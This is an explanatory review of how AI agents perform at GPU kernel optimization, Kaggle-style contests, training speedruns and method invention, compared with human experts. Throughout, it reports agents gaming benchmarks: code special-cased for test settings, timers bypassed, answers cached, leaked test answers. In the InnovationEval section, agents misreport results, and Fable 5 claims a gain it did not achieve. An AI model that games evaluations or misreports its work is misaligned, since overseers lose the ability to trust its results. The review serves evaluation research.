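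Agents that optimize against a fixed set of tests may produce kernels that are fast only on those tests. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often this happens on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks for Apple's GPUs. Three models repeatedly proposed changes to a kernel, and a program kept each change that improved the score. Gallego then tested the finished kernels on a configuration not used in the search, such as a new input size. Of the 53 kernels that gained at least 5% in speed during the search, 16 (30%) either gave wrong answers on the new configuration or were no longer at least 5% faster than the starting code.

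Most of these failures occurred because the models wrote code specifically for the test settings. In one task, every test used the value 2 for one parameter. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value and made the kernel eight times as fast. When the parameter was 3, the kernel fell back on general code that was slower than the original. Nobody had told the models to exploit the tests; they saw only which changes raised the score. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the starting code was already near the hardware's limit on the new configuration.

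The other 37 gains held up, including speedups of 4.8 to 27 times on one cryptographic task. But a few of them may not count, because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration and four kernels contained a special path written for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, the special paths disappeared. The 30% figure also comes from a single author's tests on one type of Apple chip, so it may not apply to NVIDIA kernels.

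A company that runs the same input size millions of times wants the fastest kernel for that size, and Zhang and colleagues treat specializing a kernel in this way as a legitimate optimization. Gallego's tasks, however, explicitly required general code. Lange and colleagues tested kernels on new input sizes and found that those for two simple operations lost speed, while one for part of the image model ResNet kept its advantage.

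Audits can also wrongly reject correct kernels and real speedups. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes three correct kernels that appeared to be wrong by 140% because the test gave them different random weights from the reference model. In another case, a real speedup was retracted because a badly written timing loop let the GPU's clock slow down between trials.

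### Distance from the hardware limit

Researchers can avoid some problems with baselines by calculating the shortest time that the hardware allows. *KernelBench v0.1* does this for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. The multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The GPU can do both at once, so the shortest possible total time is 0.138 milliseconds. Any kernel that appears to finish sooner must have skipped some of the work.

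Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use such limits to score kernels on 235 tasks from 124 AI models. The benchmark comes from NVIDIA, and its score depends on the kernel's running time, a baseline's running time and the theoretical limit:

score = 1 / (1 + (T_kernel − T_limit) / (T_baseline − T_limit))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50 microseconds, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. NVIDIA's own agents, which worked in rounds and could build on one another's solutions, had a median score of 0.732. A kernel with that score has closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

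NVIDIA flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels calculated the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. Others ran work where the timer did not measure it or replaced the timing function. Lin and colleagues added defences against this, but they still have a person review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

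Speedup over PyTorch was a poor guide to how close a kernel came to the hardware limit. Across the tasks, the two measures had almost no correlation (r = 0.10), and a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch while still taking more than ten times the theoretical minimum time. This is partly because PyTorch itself is often far from the limit, so even a mediocre kernel can show a large speedup. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool used to calculate these limits, reports that on KernelBench PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the minimum for single operations and 54.6 times for complete models. Real hardware may never reach the theoretical limit, though, so the remaining gap may overstate how much faster a kernel could get.

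KernelBench Hard, a separate project that one engineer runs outside working hours, also scores agents against hardware limits. According to the engineer's funding request on Manifund, agents attempt six problems on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The engineer publishes every transcript and has disqualified several impressive results after checking for reward hacking. Six problems are too few to rank agents reliably, but other people can use the transcripts to check individual results. On another track of the project, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 combined an entire computation into a single kernel that ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference code. Again, a speedup over reference code doesn't show how close the kernel came to the hardware limit.

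### Kernels for several GPUs

Large AI models run on many GPUs, which have to exchange data as they work. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests this with 87 problems from real software. GPT-5.5 did best in the June 2026 results, but it solved only 28 problems on the first attempt, 22 of them faster than the baseline. With three attempts per problem, it solved 36 and beat the baseline on 27.

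Feedback helped only a little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 24 problems in a single attempt and 35 when it could run tests, measure speed and revise its code, but it stopped improving after about 20 revisions. Most of the gains came from fixing simple bugs. The stronger models' failed kernels often ran but gave wrong results, because they divided the data incorrectly or exchanged it in the wrong order. Together AI concludes that the models' main weakness was reasoning about how the GPUs coordinate, not writing CUDA.

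Even the successful kernels were often far from optimal. One took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the baseline and a theoretical minimum of 5. A few kernels were faster than any public version, though, including one for a step in NVIDIA's software for training language models. Nobody had published an optimized version of that step, so the agent did not have to beat an expert's work.

### Targets set by engineers

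KernelQuest comes closer to a direct comparison with people. For each of its 100 tasks, an engineer wrote a Triton solution whose speedup became the target. Each agent had three runs per task, with an hour for each. To pass, a kernel had to reach the target and clear checks for correctness, precision and reward hacking. The results, published in September 2026, differ widely between systems.

| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed at least twice |
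|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.0% | 88 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.0% | 46 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.7% | 37 | 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.3% | 30 | 14 |

Each model ran in a different scaffold, so the differences in their results don't come from the models alone. Of the 1,200 runs, 170 were fast enough to pass but failed another check, so a ranking based only on speed would have counted them as successes.

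The best agent therefore matched the engineers' target within an hour on most tasks, at least when it had three tries. But Turing doesn't report how long the engineers worked, so the results don't show who would do better with equal time or money. The engineers' own kernels exceeded the targets by a median of 7% when Turing re-tested them, so an agent's kernel that only just passes may still be slightly slower than the engineer's.

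### Attention kernels and human steering

Attention is a harder test, because experts have optimized it for years. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200 GPU for seven days without human intervention. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. When it got stuck, an automatic supervisor reviewed its progress and suggested new directions. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, though experts had spent months on both kernels.

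This goes well beyond what METR's agents could do a year earlier. However, the agent had the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it started with the experts' ideas. It also tuned the kernel on the same input sizes that Chen, Ye and colleagues used for the final comparison. A follow-up makes it less likely that the gains depended on those tests. The agent adapted the kernel to another form of attention in 30 minutes, and the result was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

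*Ask, Don't Equip* describes a second project, in which agents wrote attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA GPUs under human steering. Over 16 sessions, the agents received 162 human messages and made about 11,500 tool calls. Of the messages, 58 were instructions, 44 were questions, 30 were approvals, 19 were corrections and 11 set goals. A typical message was one or two sentences long. The agents wrote all 13,800 lines of kernel code, and no human edited any of it.

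The messages mattered because the agents often tried to stop too early or kept working on the wrong part of the problem. In one case, a person asked which test cases were lowering the average. The agent found that several were still running on slow backup code, and fixing this raised the kernel's average speed from 0.44 to 0.96 times that of FlashAttention-3 in four hours. In another, the agent claimed that a kernel had reached a limit set by the GPU's registers, its fastest memory. A person asked whether the limit was real, and further work raised the kernel's relative speed from 0.84 to about 0.95. The agents could have made the necessary measurements without being asked, but a person questioned their conclusions and used expertise in computer systems to decide what to measure and when.

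*Ask, Don't Equip* also compares the steered agent with an unsteered one that had more built-in tools and reference material. On the same 26 test cases, the unsteered agent reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 133 steps, while the steered agent reached 1.13 times its speed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because each agent ran only once, their scaffolds differed, and the steered agent had already spent two days on a similar kernel. AVO's result shows that an agent can sometimes beat expert code without steering. But *Ask, Don't Equip* cites a study of a kernel-writing contest in which agents did better on every kernel with expert directions than they did alone.

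The measured speedup of the steered agents' final kernels also depends heavily on the baseline. The kernel for the newer GPU, the B200, was on average 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the 124 cases that both could run. It was on average only 1.07 times as fast as the fastest available alternative for each case, including cuDNN, and it matched or beat that alternative in 63 cases. The kernel for the older GPU was 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.10 times as fast as the best alternative.

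### Faster kernels in whole programs

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a program. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Tripling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of the time therefore makes the program only 7% faster. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The formula implies that this kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

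FastKernels, a benchmark from the software company Snowflake, measures this effect by substituting agents' kernels into production code. According to *Ask, Don't Equip*, kernels that were several times as fast in isolation made the whole program at most 1.25 times as fast. Turing reports that the strongest agent on FastKernels reached only 0.94 times the speed of the production baselines.

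## How do agents rank against people in contests and tuning tasks with a fixed score?

Kernel tasks start from working code, but a machine learning contest usually supplies only data, a problem description and a metric. Entrants' scores are public, so agents can be compared with people. On past contests, agents won medals in about 17% of attempts in 2024 and about 61% in early 2026. One agent beat 92.6% of entrants on average in eight live contests, but other agents did very badly on medical images. In May 2026, agents also beat the human record for training a small language model in the fewest steps, mostly by combining and tuning methods that people had published. On a similar tuning task, a simple search program with no built-in knowledge of neural networks did as well as a strong agent.

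### Medals on past Kaggle contests

In a typical Kaggle contest, teams build a model from a shared dataset, for example to detect cancer in tissue images, and submit predictions for test cases whose answers they can't see. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) screened 586 past contests by hand and kept 75. They rated each by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The 22 low-difficulty contests would take less than two hours, the 38 medium-difficulty ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high-difficulty ones more than ten. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU for each contest.

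MLE-bench places the agent's score on the human leaderboard and awards the medal that Kaggle's rules give for that position.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

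A bronze medal can therefore mean beating 60% of a small field or 90% of a large one. The benchmark's main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. A perfect score would require medals in 75 Kaggle contests, and only nine people have ever won that many.

In October 2024 the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, with a medal rate of 16.9%. Given eight attempts at each contest, it won a medal in 34.1% of the contests. As on RE-Bench, starting over seemed to work better than continuing. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7% with one 24-hour attempt, 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt and 17.0% with six 24-hour attempts. But this comparison favors the six attempts, because a medal in any of them counted, even if the agent could not have known which attempt was best.

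The official leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page shows that agents had improved by April 2026. It lists o1-preview at 17.1%, slightly above the original figure.

| Agent and main model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
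| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Disarray, several models | February 2026 | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

Disarray's score carries a warning because its developers disclosed that it uses leaked test answers. The best score without such a warning is 61.3%, which MLEvolve reached in 12 hours per contest and another agent, PiEvolve, reached in 24. OpenAI lists four contests whose files reveal the answers. In one, agents must predict whether a person who asks strangers for a free pizza will get one, and the data includes the giver's username. OpenAI has postponed fixing these contests to avoid invalidating earlier results. Agents whose scores carry no warning may also have used these leaks, but four contests out of 75 could add only about 5 percentage points to a medal rate, which is too little to explain the rise from 17% to 61%.

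Better models account for only part of that rise. Two teams built four agents on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agents' medal rates ranged from 38.7% to 59.6%, depending on the scaffold and the time allowed.

### Why a medal rate is not a controlled comparison

Agents and people usually weren't scored on the same test data. Kaggle often keeps a contest's test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. They checked that sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new sets. But in three of the 75 contests, the top score is barely better than the median, so even a tiny difference in score could decide whether an agent gets a medal.

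On MLE-bench, o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals per pass through the benchmark, more than the five a person needs to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank. But some of the agent's medals would not have counted towards the title, because MLE-bench also awards medals in contests where Kaggle gave none.

Agents can also use models and software that didn't exist when people entered the older contests. This may be why o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of its attempts and bronze in only 3.4%. If modern methods make some old contests easy, an agent will tend either to beat nearly everyone or to fail.

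Winners often publish their solutions, so Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o benefited from having seen such material in training. It did no better on contests whose web pages and discussions it seemed to know well. Its medal rate was 8.4% when the descriptions were rewritten to make the contests hard to recognize, compared with 8.5% for the originals. These tests provide little evidence about the much newer models at the top of the leaderboard.

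Some of the differences favour people. Contestants often have weeks or months, and many contests let them submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. An MLE-bench agent has one day and can check only whether its file has the right format. The medal rate is most useful for measuring progress from one agent to the next, with the human leaderboard as a rough guide to how hard each contest is.

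### Live contests

A contest that is still running avoids several of these problems. Everyone faces the same test data, nobody has published the winning solution, and the human entrants have current tools. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered an agent in eight ongoing Kaggle contests. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini, with one GPU and up to 24 hours per contest. The last column of the table shows what medal, if any, each of its positions would earn under MLE-bench's thresholds.

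| Contest | Position | Teams | Equivalent medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | Silver |

In eight live contests, CoMind beat 92.6% of entrants on average, and all eight of its positions would earn medals. On MLE-bench's 75 past contests, its medal rate was only 36%. The live contests may have been easier for it, since Li and colleagues chose which ones to enter, and two had fewer than 70 teams. These contests were also still in progress when its positions were recorded, so other teams may have overtaken it later.

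Kaggle entrants often share code during a contest, and CoMind relies heavily on it. The agent collects the best public programs and the most popular discussions, summarizes their strengths and weaknesses, and proposes new combinations. Up to four coding agents then try these in parallel. In five of the eight contests, the result beat the best public program. This is fair because human entrants can read the same code, but it means that CoMind's rank partly reflects other people's work. When Li and colleagues removed the public material in a test on 20 past contests, the agent did much worse and produced fewer valid submissions.

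### Medical imaging

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks from medical imaging contests, and they did much worse. Each agent ran GPT-5 for 24 hours per task on an H100. The average percentile was 9.1 for AIDE, 4.5 for ML-Master and 12.2 for R&D-Agent, and most submissions were at the 0th percentile.

These percentiles are much harsher than CoMind's 92.6% because they compare an agent with at most the ten best human entrants, not with everyone who took part. The formula is

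percentile = 1 − (rank − 1) / (number of human competitors)

If an agent is compared with only ten competitors and finishes behind all of them, it has rank 11 and a percentile of 0, even if hundreds of other teams did worse. CoMind finished outside the top ten in five of its eight live contests. On this scale, its results would average about 23%.

The agents' scores show that they still failed badly on most of the medical tasks. One task was to mark stroke-damaged brain tissue in MRI scans, scored from 0 for no overlap with the correct region to 1 for a perfect match. The best of the three agents scored 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human entry. Agents did better at rating the quality of CT scans, where R&D-Agent scored 2.66 and the human entry 2.74. This was the only task whose entire submission was a simple table of numbers.

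Agents fell far short of the human scores on most medical contests from MLE-bench, even when Kenia and colleagues gave them the winners' written reports. The agents had trouble with practical work, such as handling three-dimensional scans and very large images. They typically used only 10 to 20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time.

More time helped only some of the agents. On four tasks, extending the time limit from one day to three raised R&D-Agent's average percentile from 25 to 33 and ML-Master's from 0 to about 15, but AIDE's fell from about 17 to 6. Swings like these are unsurprising because each agent tried each task only once in the main test. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much less than the agents' lack of medical engineering skill. Their stroke results don't fit that conclusion well, since ML-Master's score rose from 0.00 with GPT-5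 to 0.65 with Claude. The higher score was still well below the human score, but the increase suggests that some of the failures were specific to a particular pairing of model and scaffold.

### Tuning by agents and by older search methods

Once a training program works, much of the remaining effort goes into tuning it. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, which has an agent do this tuning. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improves. A person writes only the instructions. According to the newsletter writer adlrocha in *Auto-research*, the agent can run 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

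The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's agent lowered it from the starting program's 0.991 or so to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials on one GPU. This shows that the loop can improve the program, but not how it compares with an expert, because no person did the same task with the same budget.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared LLMs with older programs that search for good hyperparameters. These are settings that someone has to choose before training, such as the number of layers in a model or how far each training step changes it. Two of the older programs, TPE and CMA-ES, have no knowledge of neural networks. TPE tracks which settings gave good and bad results and tries new ones that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES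 draws random settings from around its current best estimate and gradually shifts the range towards those that worked.

A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's code, and Ferreira and colleagues set the range allowed for each. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time, again with five minutes per trial, and ran three times. Some agents could change only the 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the whole training program. The agents used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model.

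| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen | Whole program | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | Whole program | 0.9770 |
| Hybrid with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| Hybrid with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

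The agent with Qwen did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings, because it kept making tiny changes near the starting point. Two other methods that used Qwen tried widely different settings but ran out of GPU memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, although Qwen had a record of which earlier trials had failed. TPE ran out of memory in 11% of trials.

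The hybrid, called Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the recent results and CMA-ES's current estimates, and nearly always chooses different settings. In one case it changed a batch size, the number of examples processed at once, from 61 to 64, because GPUs handle powers of two more efficiently. CMA-ES then learns from the results of every trial, including those where the language model chose the settings. Giving Qwen control of 80% of trials made the hybrid much worse than CMA-ES alone.

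Opus 4.6 effectively tied with TPE, a classical method, when it could rewrite the program. Its average was 0.0002 behind TPE's, while TPE's own runs varied by about 0.002. For Opus, the data therefore do not support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that classical methods beat even agents with this ability. The Qwen hybrid's lead over TPE was also well within the variation between TPE's runs. Only the Opus hybrid was more clearly ahead, and that result comes from three runs of a single task. Ferreira and colleagues also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and did not test Opus by itself on the 14 settings, where it might have done better than Qwen.

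TPE achieved this tie through search alone, trying options and using the results to choose what to try next. An agent's good score on a fixed-score task like this one is therefore not evidence of insight, which means understanding why a change should help or thinking of an option that nobody has listed. TPE could get a good score this way only because people had written a good training program and decided which values were worth trying. Unlike an agent that edits code, it could not have added a new component to the model.

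### Agents that improve research agents

If search explains much of an agent's success, a better search procedure should help even when the language model stays the same. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested this with AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of a research agent:

1. An outer agent reads the research agent's code and earlier results, then proposes a rewrite.
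2. The rewritten agent works on a set of fixed-score tasks, with a limit on how many dollars it can spend on each.
3. The system scores its solutions on data that the agent couldn't see.
4. If the average beats the current version's, the rewrite replaces it and the loop starts again.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which became the new best version in turn. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human baseline, a commercial research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Picking the best of so many rewrites partly rewards luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final version on four benchmarks not used in the selection. One used MLE-bench contests, and another was about weather forecasting, which none of the original tasks had covered. The final version matched or beat the commercial agent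 on all four.

Most of the important changes were to how the agent searches for solutions. The original agent almost always refined its best solution so far. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different one on its best solution. It also gives the language model short summaries instead of the full history, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

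The loop relied on Weco's earlier engineering, so its eight days can't be compared directly with the engineers' two years. It started from a simplified version of Weco's earlier agent, and Weco's commercial agent proposed the rewrites. The engineers had also built their product for general use rather than tuning it for these tasks, this model, and this budget.

Srikanth and colleagues also found less reward hacking, which they measured by how often a kernel's apparent speedup failed to carry over when the kernel was used in a training program. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the commercial agent is about three cases.

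If improved agents were also better at improving agents, progress could accelerate. Srikanth and colleagues let an improved agent propose the rewrites and compared it with the commercial agent in the same role. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents can be compared with people who are actively working on the same problem. Its main track is a race for the shortest training time. METR (2026) counted four official records on that track from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were custom-built systems, and METR considers their contributions relatively shallow.

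The AI company Prime Intellect used another track, where the aim is to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Entrants can change the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model at each step) and related settings, but not the model or the data. The standard optimizer needs 3,500 steps, and the public record was 3,225 when the agents started, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

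Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They used 14,000 GPU hours on about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, both below the human record, which had fallen to 2,990 in the meantime.

The agents had help from people. They could read other entrants' public submissions, which supplied several of the methods in their best programs. Staff at Prime Intellect also intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were checks on progress, but some corrected rule violations or got a stuck agent moving again. Claude Code repeatedly stopped after declaring that it had exhausted its options, and it lost about 22 hours this way in its first session. It discovered one of its most useful methods only because someone restarted it and it then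 looked at the latest public submissions.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect cut off internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs, as Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes. Each run had eight GPUs. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was by then 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap:

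(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 0.82

Opus 5 was next with 2,920 steps, which closed 54% of the gap. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and had closed only 41% of the gap after the first day. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the most promising one, so most of these results are the best of several runs. Many contributors built up the human record by sharing ideas, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on it.

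The models mostly had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Prime Intellect reports that weaker models often gave up on an idea after one failed run, even when the failure came from a bug in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful method for this reason. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by re-tuning a setting that hadn't helped earlier. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

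These are examples of research judgment, even though the task has a fixed score. The differences also suggest that an agent's habits depend on the task. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments with a new random seed. But on the speedrun, agents have a clear reason to measure random variation, because a record counts only if the average of eight runs passes a strict threshold.

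None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In May, Prime Intellect had required every idea to pass a novelty check before the agents tested it. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. That was a single round with two agents, and most new optimizer ideas proposed by people also fail.

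## Can agents invent machine learning methods that match published ones?

An agent could do well on the NanoGPT speedrun without inventing a method. Several automatically scored benchmarks try to make that harder by withholding the published method that raised the score, or by letting agents change only one part of a system. Agents have seldom matched the published methods on these benchmarks. In Epoch AI's test of October 2026, the better of two agents achieved 35% of a published method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, and the other achieved no gain. Agents that already knew the method also fell short of it, so they had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them.

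### SDPO, the method the agents had to match

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. The agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

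SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. In a standard method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score, often just pass or fail. Every token in an attempt (a word or a piece of one) then receives the same credit or blame, known as its advantage:

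advantage in GRPO = (score of this attempt) − (average score of all attempts at the problem)

If one of four attempts passes, every token in it gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the other three gets −0.25. A failed program may be one character away from correct, but GRPO gives every token in it the same penalty. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

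SDPO relies on the fact that a model can often spot its mistake once it sees feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The model doesn't write a new answer. The training program adds the feedback to the model's input and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old answer:

advantage in SDPO = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

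Suppose a model writes code that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. The probability of the "+ 1" that includes n might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which gives an advantage of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Most of the program stays about as likely as before and gets an advantage near zero, so training mainly changes the faulty part.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with both SDPO and GRPO. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, it reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to equal GRPO's final result. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and GRPO averaged 66.6%. These results also depended on details beyond the central idea. For example, training was more stable when the copy of the model that judged the old answers changed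 slowly.

### What two agents achieved with 3,000 GPU-hours each

Epoch AI cut off internet access for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and gave each model a generous 3,000 GPU-hours. A training run in Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use experiments took about six hours on four GPUs, so each model had enough compute for around 125 runs of that size.

Of the two agents, only Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. If the baseline scored 41.2% on LiveCodeBench and SDPO scored 48.8%, Sol's method would score about 43.9%. But the method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method within the task's rules, its share of SDPO's gain fell to 15%, or a score of about 42.3% in the same example. They think even this gain came from copying earlier methods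 that Sol had access to.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it had. Both agents had got stuck and started repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves random choices, so the scores of such runs differ slightly, and reporting the best of many gives a higher number even if the method is no better. Suppose a useless method has the same average score as the baseline, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. This looks like progress compared with a single baseline run, but repeating the baseline just as often would produce the same gain.

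The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a laboratory that used these agents would have to check every result by hand.

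### Agents that already knew the method

An agent can fail to match a paper because it never has the right idea, or because it has the idea but can't make it work. Epoch AI could partly separate these explanations because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published score.

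Astra came closest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, which it took as evidence against a method known to work. Weaker models had done the same on the speedrun.

Agents that were given the paper still fell somewhat short of its result, so Owen and Bye conclude that execution remains a bottleneck. Ideas were also a bottleneck, because the agents that had not seen the paper did not come up with anything comparable to SDPO. Astra's higher score is consistent with this, though Astra is also a newer model than Sol. There is no human comparison, and a skilled engineer with the paper and 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall somewhat short of the published result. InnovationEval has so far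 used only one target paper.

### How MLS-Bench isolates a method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much wider range of problems, with 140 tasks in 12 domains, but used far less computing for each task. Running the whole benchmark takes about 705 hours on an H100 GPU, or about five hours per task. In each task, the agent has to improve one component of a machine learning system, such as its optimizer or the loss function it is trained to reduce.

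Agents could easily raise their scores in other ways, for instance by training for longer or using a bigger model. MLS-Bench limits this through several rules:

- The agent can edit only the part of the code that contains the component.
- Settings that all methods share, such as the number of passes through the data, stay within fixed ranges. A setting that belongs to the method itself, such as the schedule of step sizes in a new optimizer, remains open to change.
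- Where an agent can alter the model's structure, the evaluator counts its trainable parameters and rejects submissions over a limit.
- Each method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

Tight limits on what agents can edit could also rule out good ideas, so Lyu and colleagues made the editable part of each task just large enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. They rebuilt those methods inside it and kept the task only if the rebuilt versions reproduced the methods' published performance.

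These human methods also set the scoring scale. On each metric, the worst human method gets 0, the best gets 50, and a theoretically perfect result, where one exists, gets 100. If the human methods range from 60% to 80% accuracy, an agent with 70% scores 25 and one with 90% scores 75. A task's score is the geometric mean over its settings, so a method that scores 0 in one setting gets 0 for the whole task. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because the best method in one setting is often not the best in another.

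Each agent could take 20 actions and run three tests before submitting. The table has the average over all 12 domains and the results for eight of them.

| Domain | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
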